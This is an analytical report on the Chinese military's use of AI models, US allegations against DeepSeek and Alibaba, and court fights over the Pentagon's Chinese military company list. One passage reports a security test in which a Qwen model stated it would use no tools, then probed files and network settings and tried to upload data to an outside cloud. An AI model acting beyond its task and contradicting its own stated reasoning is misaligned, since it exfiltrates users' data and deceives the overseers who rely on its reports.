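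Companies have ordinary business reasons to bid. A first public contract can lead to invitation-only work with higher margins than civilian customers offer, and registered military suppliers qualify for subsidies. Incentives, certifications and procurement platforms turn commercial technology firms into PLA suppliers, according to an analysis cited by RUSI, a London defence think tank. The CSET data lists 3,789 organisations as bidders, so the PLA seldom needs to compel companies to bid.

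### A ladder of involvement

Contract counts do not show what a model's developer did, or whether it knew about the military use. The reported cases fall into five levels of developer involvement, from none to alleged help with military operations.

| Rung | What the company does | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Open use | Publishes a model, which the PLA or a contractor downloads | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and other Chinese models; Meta's Llama |
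| Resale | Sells a product or service that an intermediary passes on to the PLA | Huawei's chips; Nvidia's chips |
| Knowing sale | Sells its own product to the PLA | The drone makers JOUAV and Tengden; 100 Trust, which sells AI computing systems; DeepSeek (alleged) |
| Development | Builds something to the PLA's order | iFlytek Digital; Tsinghua and other universities |
| Data or operations | Hands over data or helps in an operation | DeepSeek and Alibaba (alleged); Zhipu (suspected) |

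Several companies can be involved in the same military contract to different degrees. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, describe Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company in a coal-mining region that won one of the biggest PLA contracts involving DeepSeek. 100 Trust knows its customer and holds clearance for classified work. It builds mainly on Huawei's processors, so these reach the PLA through an intermediary. Huawei may well know where they go, but it declined to discuss military use of its chips with Reuters. DeepSeek would only have needed to publish its model weights.

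Chinese state media have shown armed versions of Unitree's robot dogs in military drills. According to FDD, the company acknowledged in a stock exchange filing in March 2026 that it had received funding from sources connected to the military. Neither fact shows whether the PLA bought those robots from Unitree or from a dealer.

The ladder measures what a company does, which can differ from how much the PLA benefits. A free model may be more useful to the PLA than anything a contractor builds to order. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, argue that chip controls hold back the PLA because commercial laboratories, rather than the government, build China's most capable models. If they are right, slowing the laboratories slows the PLA even if every laboratory would rather avoid working with it.

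### DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in military documents

Among Chinese models, the PLA favoured DeepSeek's in 2025. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, The Jerusalem Post reported in October that year. It found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek but only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba did not reply to questions about military use of Qwen.

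Since then the PLA has sought a wider range of models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises a joint investigation of Chinese models that two House committees published in November 2026. In a notice from January 2026, the PLA sought servers for a command system that would work with both DeepSeek and Qwen. In another, from May, it listed DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and the models of MiniMax, a Shanghai company, and required all four families to run on an internal military network without internet access. These requirements suggest open use, because a model on an isolated network needs no help from its maker, and a buyer who lists four competing models is probably not relying on a special relationship with any of their developers.

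The requested uses range from office work to combat. McFaul and Bresnick found one PLA unit that wanted a DeepSeek-based system to translate, draft documents and analyse flight paths, and another that wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles. A third request concerned propaganda and "psychological attack". In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's export-controlled H100 chips to run versions of DeepSeek and Qwen for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. IANS also mentions a plan to have DeepSeek or Qwen generate medical records.

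In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres per hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. Speed is also a poor measure of such a system, since any computer can produce assessments quickly and the planners' difficulty is knowing which ones to trust.

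Chinese military researchers have raised similar doubts. Cheung and Lau cite researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defence Academy who consider R1 too large for small unmanned platforms. They think DeepSeek's V3 is more suitable, but it reasons less well and sometimes gives unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other PLA writers are more enthusiastic, but some of their evidence is weak. One paper puts DeepSeek at about one-eighth the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

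American models have also been used in Chinese military research. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions, by training an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta replied that the PLA was not authorised to use its models and that one outdated American model hardly mattered. Its licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce that in China. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, judges that the PLA has very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI alongside those of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba.

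Keeping a model closed only partly protects it from military use. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents in which Chinese researchers used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train systems for defence. The military researchers did this distillation themselves, without going through a Chinese AI company. PLA papers mention Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic too, so a mention in one does not prove that a developer supports the PLA.

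### The charges against DeepSeek

In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters in an interview that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations (Taipei Times, 2025). The official said this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to DeepSeek's models.

The official also said that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus and had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. According to the official, the company was named more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry. The official further claimed that DeepSeek had large volumes of Nvidia's H100 chips, despite the American export ban, and had tried to get around the controls through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

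DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices, the chips or the shell companies, and two Chinese ministries did not reply. Nvidia said it does not support parties that have violated export controls. Reuters could not verify the procurement data, and the official declined to say whether DeepSeek's attempts to evade the controls had succeeded.

The 150 mentions are the easiest of these claims to believe, because other researchers have found many such records. They are also the least damaging, since a tender that names DeepSeek is evidence only of open use. If true, the claim about technology services would amount to knowing sale, and the claim about user information would be the most serious form of involvement. The only public evidence for either claim is the official's word. American lawmakers had earlier inferred from DeepSeek's privacy statements that it sends American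 users' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, but that does not show that the authorities have asked for the data.

DeepSeek's silence is poor evidence either way, because Chinese law requires companies to keep intelligence work secret. The official may also have had good sources that the government could not reveal. The State Department had a chance to strengthen its case when Reuters returned to the subject in October 2025, but its spokesperson repeated the charge in almost the same words.

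The House investigation a year later added many procurement records but identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. In their most serious new finding about a company's conduct, the committees reported that people associated with a cyber intelligence bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence usage, that means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for a firmer judgment. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed, and they could have come to buy software, recruit engineers or give instructions. The report's contents page lists a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published (House Homeland Security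 Committee, 2026). A White House memo makes similarly serious allegations against Alibaba.

### What public tenders cannot show

Tenders show what the PLA wants to buy, but not whether a supplier delivered it. In November 2024 the PLA asked for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, and Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of such requests from 2023 and 2024 and found the PLA pursuing AI for every domain of warfare.

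Tenders are hard to count. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui for a cyber range, a network on which soldiers practise hacking. The range would use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House report cites a notice with the same two phrases but dates it to 10 July. These may be two projects or one project advertised twice, so a tally of notices that mention DeepSeek may count the same project twice. Counts also depend on the search terms used, which is one reason why those for 2025 range from a dozen (Reuters) to 150 (the State Department). Even 150 is a tiny number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, by Cheung and Lau's estimate.

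A contract award is better evidence than a procurement request, but it does not prove delivery. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Force's procurement department barred 100 Trust from all military contracts for a year for submitting falsified documents in a bid. Sun sees the case as a warning against measuring Chinese military AI by counting contracts. 100 Trust is only one company, but it is prominent, and it says Xi has reviewed its products three times.

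Other gaps in the data make the PLA's use of AI look smaller than it is. Classified contracts never appear on the public platform, so McFaul and colleagues think their figures are almost certainly too low. An engineer who downloads Qwen onto a military computer leaves no procurement record. The ownership data are also weak, because the CSET researchers relied on what companies say about themselves. They expect that many of the "nontraditional" suppliers have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

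Beijing has already restricted foreign access to company registers, court records and academic databases, and Sun warns that it could restrict access to military procurement notices next.

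## What is known about Alibaba's dealings with the state and the military?

Outsiders can examine Alibaba more closely than most of the companies whose models the PLA names in its procurement notices. It publishes financial accounts for American investors, one of its clashes with a ministry became public, and a leaked White House memo contains specific accusations against it.

### The company

Alibaba is a Cayman Islands company run from Hangzhou, with shares traded in Hong Kong and New York. No state body is known to control it. Public shareholders do not control it either, because the Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers, can nominate a majority of the directors. Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* warns investors about the risks of its unequal voting rights. Foreign ownership gives foreign customers little protection from Beijing, because Alibaba's subsidiaries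 in China must obey Chinese law whoever owns the parent.

Alibaba still gets most of its revenue from shopping, but its growth is in cloud computing, which means renting out processing power and software over the internet. Total revenue rose 10% to 271.5 billion yuan ($40.5 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, while cloud revenue rose 53%, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*. Cloud revenue was 61 billion yuan, including nearly 18 billion from AI products. The division that develops the Qwen models and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of only 4.4 billion, according to 饶 (2026) in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Alibaba's capital spending over the latest two quarters was 118 billion yuan, equal to almost a third of its three-year plan for AI and cloud infrastructure.

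Alibaba also designs AI chips through a subsidiary, T-Head, which applied in November 2026 to list its shares in Hong Kong. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, has made superintelligence the company's declared aim and wants 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Сизов (2026) in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*. These plans still depend partly on American policy. After the new American restrictions on compute in November, Wu told investors that cloud revenue might grow by only 30% to 45% in 2027 and that Alibaba might build less computing capacity than planned, 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) reported. Alibaba therefore has a strong commercial reason to avoid military work, or at least to conceal it.

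Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world, but Alibaba has not always released the weights of its largest ones. Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, was the first Max model with public weights (*Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, 2026). Three months later Alibaba kept its successor, Qwen4-Max, closed. It promised to release smaller versions, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). One plausible reason is that Alibaba is losing a lot of money on AI and wants to charge for its best model. Safety may be another, since Alibaba told developers that it had removed training data aimed at improving the model's attack skills, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026).

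The change also affects what outsiders can infer from military documents. A tender that names Qwen3.8-Max is evidence only of the use of openly available weights. If Qwen4-Max were found on a military network, Alibaba or a reseller would have had to supply it, unless someone had stolen the weights.

### The White House memo

On 14 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had seen a White House national security memo accusing Alibaba of supporting Chinese military "operations" against targets in the United States. The memo was dated 1 November, according to Barchart, two days after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed a trade truce.

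The memo accused Alibaba of giving the Chinese government and the PLA access to customer data, including IP addresses (which identify internet connections), Wi-Fi information and payment records. Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025) quotes its further allegation that Alibaba provided "different AI-related services". Firstpost's *Alibaba enabled Chinese military cyber activity, provided data access, US memo alleges* (2025) also reports the allegation that Alibaba employees passed on knowledge of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has a fix.

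Officials had declassified some top-secret intelligence for the memo, according to Reuters, which suggests that the charges rested on more than press reports and readings of Chinese law. But the Financial Times did not publish the memo, so outsiders can't see what kind of intelligence it was or how confident the analysts were. The newspaper also did not specify which capabilities Alibaba had supplied, which operations they had served, or whether Washington meant to respond. The memo gave no details of the American targets, according to Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025). The Financial Times said it could not independently verify the claims, and it later stood by its reporting. The White House and the CIA declined to comment.

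Alibaba called the assertions "completely false". AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company attributed the leak to "a rogue voice" who wanted to undermine the trade deal. The denial is broad but includes no evidence that outsiders could check, and the duty of secrecy in the National Intelligence Law would probably have forced Alibaba to deny the charge even if it were true. The Chinese embassy's denial was narrower. Its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, said the government would never require companies to provide data "located in foreign countries" in violation of local laws, but he did not mention foreigners' data that a company stores in China.

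Alibaba's suspicion about the motive for the leak is reasonable, but the motive is little evidence of whether the memo is true. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Alibaba is helping Chinese military to target U.S., White House memo claims*, a repost of a CNBC article, reports that Andy Rothman, who runs a consulting firm on China, also wondered whether hawks in the administration were trying to undercut the deal with Xi. He noted that Trump had not commented on the report. American officials had turned against Alibaba before the truce. On 7 October Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, told Congress in a letter that the Pentagon had concluded that Alibaba belonged on its list of Chinese military companies, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025). The letter makes it unlikely that one opponent of the trade deal invented the whole case, though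 it does not confirm any of the memo's three charges.

Within days, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, was treating the charges as settled. In *Moolenaar* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), he argued that Alibaba "has no choice" but to hand over customers' data and software flaws, and that if it refused it would suffer as its founder, Jack Ma, had. His argument rests on what Chinese law permits, and it would apply equally to any company in China. Ma is also a poor example, since he fell from favour after publicly criticising financial regulators, and nobody has shown that he refused to hand over data. However, Alibaba has been punished over a software flaw, and that case bears on the memo's charge about zero-days.

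### The Log4j flaw

Log4j is a free software component that an enormous number of programs use to record events. In late 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, discovered that an attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a particular string of text. Often the attacker only had to type the string into a chat window or login form.

Chen reported the flaw on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit whose volunteers maintain Log4j, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. Apache had a fix by 6 December, several days before the flaw became public. Asia Financial reported that Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, publicly praised Chen for telling the developers privately. The security industry expects anyone who finds a flaw to tell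 those who can fix it and to keep quiet until it is fixed.

MIIT learned of the Log4j2 flaw from a third party on 9 December, fifteen days after Apache heard about it. Later that month it suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on cyber threats. In the English rendering of the notice in BestHub's *Why Alibaba Cloud Was Suspended Over Unreported Log4j2 Vulnerability*, the ministry complained that the company had failed to report promptly and so had not effectively supported its work on vulnerabilities. Alibaba Cloud could regain the partnership if it corrected the problems. Global Times, a state newspaper, called the suspension a warning to other technology companies in *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*.

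According to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, Alibaba Cloud promised the next day to improve its compliance. The company said that its engineer had followed industry norms and that it had not at first understood how severe the flaw was.

Rules on software flaws issued by MIIT and two other agencies had taken effect on 1 September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in a network product it supplies must report it to MIIT's platform within two days, a requirement known as the 48-hour rule. If the flaw is in a component made by someone else, the company must also notify that maker immediately. The rules forbid anyone to pass details of an undisclosed flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. They encourage, but do not require, people who find flaws in other companies' products to tell the ministry.

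Under these rules Chen was right to tell Apache. Alibaba Cloud broke the two-day limit if its own products contained Log4j, which is likely given how common the component was. But MIIT announced no fine, and suspending a partnership looks more like a rebuke for poor cooperation than a penalty for breaking the law.

The two-day limit worries foreign governments because a fix usually takes longer, so MIIT can know about a flaw while users are still exposed. In 2022 an American government board that reviewed the Log4j case warned that this could give Beijing time to exploit flaws before anyone could repair them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, traced how reports to MIIT's platform can reach bodies tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Since September 2026 the European Union has also required makers of digital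 products to report flaws to the authorities within 24 hours, but only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The authorities therefore learn of few flaws that would give them a new means of attack.

The Log4j case offers evidence both for and against the memo's charge. In November 2021 Alibaba's security staff told an American foundation about one of the most valuable software flaws ever found, and did not tell their own government for two weeks. This shows that the company had no automatic channel to MIIT at the time. It is less certain that nobody at Alibaba told an intelligence agency, since the agency would not have announced it. Alibaba promised to do better after the suspension, and the American memo appeared almost four years later, so the company's independence in 2021 is weak evidence about its behaviour in 2025.

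Part of the charge may have an innocent explanation. Every supplier of network products in China, including foreign ones, must report vulnerabilities to MIIT. If Alibaba now does so and some of its reports reach the security services, an American analyst could fairly write that Alibaba's knowledge of zero-days reaches the Chinese state. It would be much more serious if employees gave flaws directly to military hackers. The published accounts are too short to show which of the two the intelligence described.

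### Work for the government, the police and an arms maker

Alibaba has been open about having the Chinese state as a customer. In 2016 it began building Hangzhou's City Brain, which uses traffic cameras to control traffic lights and alert the police to accidents. Reuters reported in 2019 that Alibaba had also developed the Communist Party's study app, Xuexi Qiangguo. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell a Shanghai police database said to hold records on about a billion people. Security researchers concluded that the database had been hosted on Alibaba's cloud, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Shanghai authorities had called in company executives.

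The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that the police had an office on Alibaba's Hangzhou campus, where staff could report suspected crimes and officers could request data. In 2020 The New York Times and the research firm IPVM found that Alibaba Cloud's website had shown customers how to use its software to detect the faces of Uyghurs and other minorities. Alibaba said that it was dismayed, that the feature had existed only in a test, and that it had removed ethnic labels from its products. Nobody has shown that a customer used the feature.

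These cases make the memo's charge about customer data more believable for people in China, because police there have routine ways to get data from Alibaba. They are much weaker evidence about foreign customers. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that Belgium's security service was watching for possible espionage at the Liège airport hub of Alibaba's logistics company, which handles data on European shipments. Alibaba denied wrongdoing, and Belgian authorities have published no finding against it.

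Alibaba's clearest documented link to the defence industry is Qianxun Spatial, which it founded with the state arms maker Norinco in 2015. Qianxun sells high-precision positioning services based on BeiDou, China's counterpart to GPS. Surveyors, farmers and makers of self-driving cars use such services, but the PLA also uses BeiDou in combat training and airborne operations. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, found that Qianxun shares two drone-related patents with Norinco, one of them on high-precision positioning. It also found that Qianxun had worked on BeiDou with two companies that have sold to the PLA. These findings don't prove that Alibaba's own staff worked on a weapon. *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding* (Tang, 2026) quotes Alibaba's statement that it is not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy". That statement fits poorly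 with Alibaba's role in Qianxun, because a positioning company founded jointly with an arms maker is close to what the strategy was designed to produce.

### A Qwen model and a server in Beijing

The Pentagon added Alibaba to its public list in June 2026, and Alibaba sued two weeks later, complaining that it had received no substantial evidence or explanation (Dang, 2026, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*). Separate American charges of distillation against Chinese developers concern the copying of technology, not work for the military.

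On 26 October the Canadian AI company Cohere, a competitor of Alibaba, published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, an account of a security test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a smaller open-weight model. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting a type of malware. The model's written reasoning stated that it would use no tools, but the model then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to a storage area on Alibaba's cloud in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

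An open-weight model that can run commands on an internet-connected computer can send files anywhere, even when a company runs it on its own machines and wherever its weights came from. The finding therefore challenges the common belief that running a model this way keeps data inside the company, though that is still true of a model that only produces text.

Espionage is nevertheless an unlikely explanation. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and it saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. When it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote an ordinary detection rule. Researchers whom TechCrunch consulted thought a training quirk more likely, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). If Alibaba trained the model on practice tasks that ended with uploading a result to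 its own cloud, the model could have learned the habit there. Cohere also has a commercial interest in the matter, because it sells models to governments and companies that might otherwise use Qwen for free. The day after the accusation, Alibaba had still not answered questions from two technology publications, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), although it can look up who owned the storage area and whether other copies of the model had sent anything there.

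### What could be checked

Alibaba's work for the Chinese police, its venture with Norinco and the PLA's interest in Qwen are established. The memo's charges go further, and the public evidence for them varies.

| Charge in the memo | Grade | Public evidence | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data goes to the government and the PLA | Plausible for data in China; unsupported for foreign customers | Legal powers and reported police access, but no known case involving the PLA | An outside audit of who has opened foreign customers' records |
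| AI services for the PLA | Partly supported | PLA notices name Qwen, but nobody has published a contract with Alibaba | A contract, an invoice or a military customer account |
| Staff pass on unpatched flaws | Plausible through MIIT; unsupported as a direct transfer to the PLA | The 48-hour rule and Alibaba's promise to comply better | The dates on which Alibaba, Beijing and the software's maker learned of a particular flaw |
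| Support for operations against American targets | Unsupported | None | The name of one operation and what Alibaba contributed |

The charge about AI services is the easiest to accept and the least unusual. Rothman said that all the big American cloud companies have contracts with the US government, and several serve the Pentagon. If Alibaba sells the PLA computing time, it is a military supplier in the same sense as Amazon and Microsoft. That would be a good reason for Washington to restrict Alibaba's access to American chips, but it would not show that the company spies on its customers.

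The American government could strengthen its case on software flaws at relatively little risk by naming one that Alibaba found and Chinese hackers used before it was repaired. Independent researchers could then compare the dates. Naming a flaw does little harm once the maker has repaired it and users have installed the fix. It might still reveal how American intelligence learned of the transfer, which may be why officials have not done so.

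Alibaba could publish how many requests for foreign customers' data it receives from Chinese authorities, as American cloud companies do for US government requests. Chinese secrecy law would probably keep intelligence requests out of the count. An outside audit of Alibaba's data centres abroad would be more informative, because auditors could look for connections from China that no customer had asked for.

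## How does American law label a firm a Chinese military company, and do the labels survive in court?

In June 2026 the Pentagon labelled Alibaba a "Chinese military company". The law behind the label, Section 1260H, does not require the Pentagon to show that a company works for the PLA, despite what the phrase suggests. The Pentagon's published reasons for listing Alibaba do not mention the PLA, although the White House memo had alleged seven months before the listing that Alibaba worked for it.

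### What the law requires

In 1998, Congress first asked the Pentagon to identify "Communist Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes how the definition has grown in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). The original law covered companies that the PLA owned or controlled and companies that the Defense Intelligence Agency had named in its publications. In 2004, Congress added companies with links to Chinese ministries or the defence industry. It created the current law, Section 1260H, in 2021 and widened it in December 2024.

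A firm qualifies as a Chinese military company only if it does business in the United States, directly or indirectly. It must also either have a certain kind of tie to one of several Chinese state bodies or count as a contributor to China's defence industry.

The state bodies include the PLA, the police, the Ministry of State Security and three bodies with civilian duties: MIIT, the technology ministry; the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which manages the central government's holdings in state enterprises; and SASTIND, which oversees science and technology for the defence industry. It is enough that one of these bodies owns or controls the firm, or that the firm acts as its agent. Since the 2024 amendment, it is also enough that the firm is "affiliated with" one, which Congress defined as being "in close formal or informal association".

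Under the law, a company can qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base" by knowingly receiving state help through the science programmes of military planning bodies, by being affiliated with MIIT, SASAC or the PLA, or by having its premises in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone. Selection as a "Single Champion", a state title for leading manufacturers in narrow fields, also counts.

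Courts have not settled whether the Pentagon must separately show that such a company contributes to the defence industry. A district judge held in 2025 that it must. The federal appeals court in Washington assumed the same in August 2026 in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), but only because both sides agreed on the point. If no separate showing is necessary, a close association with MIIT is enough to make a company a military-civil fusion contributor, even if it has never sold anything to the military.

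The label therefore covers companies as different as the arms maker Norinco and makers of solar panels and car batteries.

### What the label does

The list began as a way to embarrass companies and warn others about dealing with them. Congress has since added legal penalties, mostly through annual defence laws.

Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies or businesses they control. From 30 June 2027 it may not buy their goods and services through other suppliers either. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) describes an exception for components, under which a contractor could still supply the Pentagon with a machine that contains a listed company's part, but not with that company's finished product.

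The lobbying rule, which also took effect on 30 June 2026, bars the Pentagon from contracting with a company if that company, its parent or a subsidiary employs a lobbyist who also lobbies for a listed company. If one Washington firm represents both an American aircraft maker and Alibaba, the aircraft maker has to leave the firm or give up its Pentagon contracts, unless the firm drops Alibaba. Most lobbying firms with defence clients would drop Alibaba.

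Listed companies also lose access to certain funding from the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. For biotechnology companies, being listed is also one of the conditions for a planned ban on using federal funds to buy their services.

The label does not stop ordinary Americans from buying Alibaba's products or shares. But the Treasury keeps a separate list of Chinese companies whose shares Americans may not trade, and the president must report to Congress on whether any company on the Pentagon's list belongs there too. Exporters may also have to be more careful. According to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026), the Commerce Department treated being on the predecessor list as a "red flag", a sign that an exporter should check whether it needs a licence.

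### The list that appeared twice

On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon released an updated list through the Federal Register, the government's official journal. About an hour later the Pentagon had the journal take it down and gave no explanation. A nearly identical list appeared on 8 June, a few weeks after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing. According to WilmerHale, the main difference was that the February version had apparently removed two Chinese memory chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, while the June version kept them.

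The timing suggests that diplomacy influenced when the Pentagon published the list, though there is no direct evidence of this. In both February and June, the Pentagon published the same one-sentence justification for listing WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that runs drug research for other firms. The internal report that supports this justification is dated 29 May, more than three months after the Pentagon first announced its conclusion, though there may have been earlier drafts.

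*DOW Releases List of Chinese Military Companies*, from the Department of War (also called the Department of Defense), puts the number of entities on the June list at 188. Fortune (2026) compares this with 20 under the earlier law a few years before. The new total and the 65 additions both include subsidiaries, and only 17 of the additions are companies listed in their own right, among them Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. The department removed ten entities because it found that they did not operate in the United States, so their removal doesn't show whether they have ties to the Chinese military.

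DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are not among the 17, despite the State Department's accusations against DeepSeek, possibly because the law covers only companies with some business in the United States. The list is therefore a poor guide to which Chinese AI developers are closest to the PLA.

### Is a regulator an affiliate?

The Department of Defense's published case against Alibaba is two sentences long. According to its *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated with SASAC", the Chinese agency that oversees state-owned companies, and is a military-civil fusion contributor because it is affiliated with MIIT, the industry ministry. The entry for Baidu gives the same two grounds in the same words.

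The Pentagon makes larger claims about other companies. It describes JOUAV, a drone maker, as directly affiliated with the PLA. It lists Unitree partly because SASAC indirectly owns some of the company and partly because Unitree is a "Little Giant", a title that MIIT has given to more than 10,000 specialised smaller companies. It says BYD has ties to SASAC and MIIT and a link to a military-civil fusion zone. Alibaba's entry contains none of the charges in the White House memo. They may be in the classified version of the list, which goes to Congress. The Pentagon may also have chosen grounds that are easier to defend than intelligence reports.

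Alibaba sued on 23 June. It says its business is commercial and unconnected with the military, as Dang reported, and it told the court that the Pentagon's findings had "no basis in fact or law". If the Pentagon means only that MIIT regulates Alibaba, the company can reply that being regulated by a ministry does not make it the ministry's affiliate.

If being regulated by MIIT amounted to a "close formal or informal association", Apple and Tesla would also be affiliates of the ministry. Apple needs MIIT's permission to connect its phones to Chinese networks, Tesla needs the ministry's approval for the cars it builds in Shanghai, and both companies do business in the United States. A judge might refuse to call either of them a Chinese military company, but the definition of affiliation gives no reason to treat them differently from Alibaba. The MIIT ground can distinguish Alibaba from Apple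 only if it refers to something more than regulation, such as joint research, state funding or work on the ministry's own projects.

Alibaba has ties of that kind. Until the Log4j dispute, Alibaba Cloud was MIIT's partner in sharing information on cyber threats, which is much closer to the legal definition than holding a licence is. Alibaba's joint venture with Norinco, which SASAC owns, may be what the Pentagon means by an indirect affiliation. The Pentagon did not say in its notice whether it relied on either tie. The government filed the record behind the listing with the court on 30 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), so the judge can see what the Pentagon relied on.

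Comparisons with foreign companies do not always work in court. The drone maker DJI argued that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same Chinese state recognition that the Pentagon was using against it. The appeals court rejected the comparison, holding that the Pentagon had never considered those companies and did not have to investigate every similar business in the world before listing one. Alibaba would therefore gain little by arguing that Apple is not on the list. It would do better to argue that the Pentagon's reasoning would also cover companies that clearly do not belong there, an argument that helped persuade the judge in WuXi's case.

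### The record in court

Chinese companies have done better in these cases than the government's wide discretion might suggest, but a victory has not always removed the label.

| Company | What the courts decided | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | March 2021: too little evidence, under the earlier law | Judge blocked it; the Pentagon later dropped it |
| DJI | September 2025: Pentagon wins. August 2026: appeals court partly reverses | Stays while the lower court reconsiders |
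| WuXi AppTec | August 2026: the Pentagon misread its own evidence | Judge blocked it for the duration of the case |
| Hesai | August 2026: the Pentagon should have given notice and a chance to reply | Stays while the Pentagon repeats the process |
| Alibaba | October 2026: judge suspends the lobbying rule for Alibaba | Stays |

The Pentagon based its label of Xiaomi, the phone maker, largely on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, which hundreds of other entrepreneurs had also received. Under an executive order of November 2020, the label would have barred Americans from investing in Xiaomi's shares (Morrison Foerster, 2021). In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a government action until the court decides the case. Two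 months later, in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, the same judge blocked the label of Luokung, a Chinese mapping company (Contreras, 2021).

The judge in Xiaomi's case interpreted "affiliated" narrowly, to mean effective control or common ownership. Congress's 2024 definition is much broader, so Alibaba cannot count on the reasoning that helped Xiaomi.

DJI's case shows how little evidence can support one part of a designation. China's economic planning agency had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status it shares with more than 1,600 others. The Pentagon relied on a news article reporting that such centres receive tax breaks and cash subsidies of 5 million to 15 million yuan (roughly $700,000 to $2 million). From this it inferred that DJI was knowingly receiving help from a body tied to military planning. DJI's lawyers said the company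 had never received anything through the recognition. The appeals court found the Pentagon's inference reasonable and gave no weight to the lawyers' unsupported statement.

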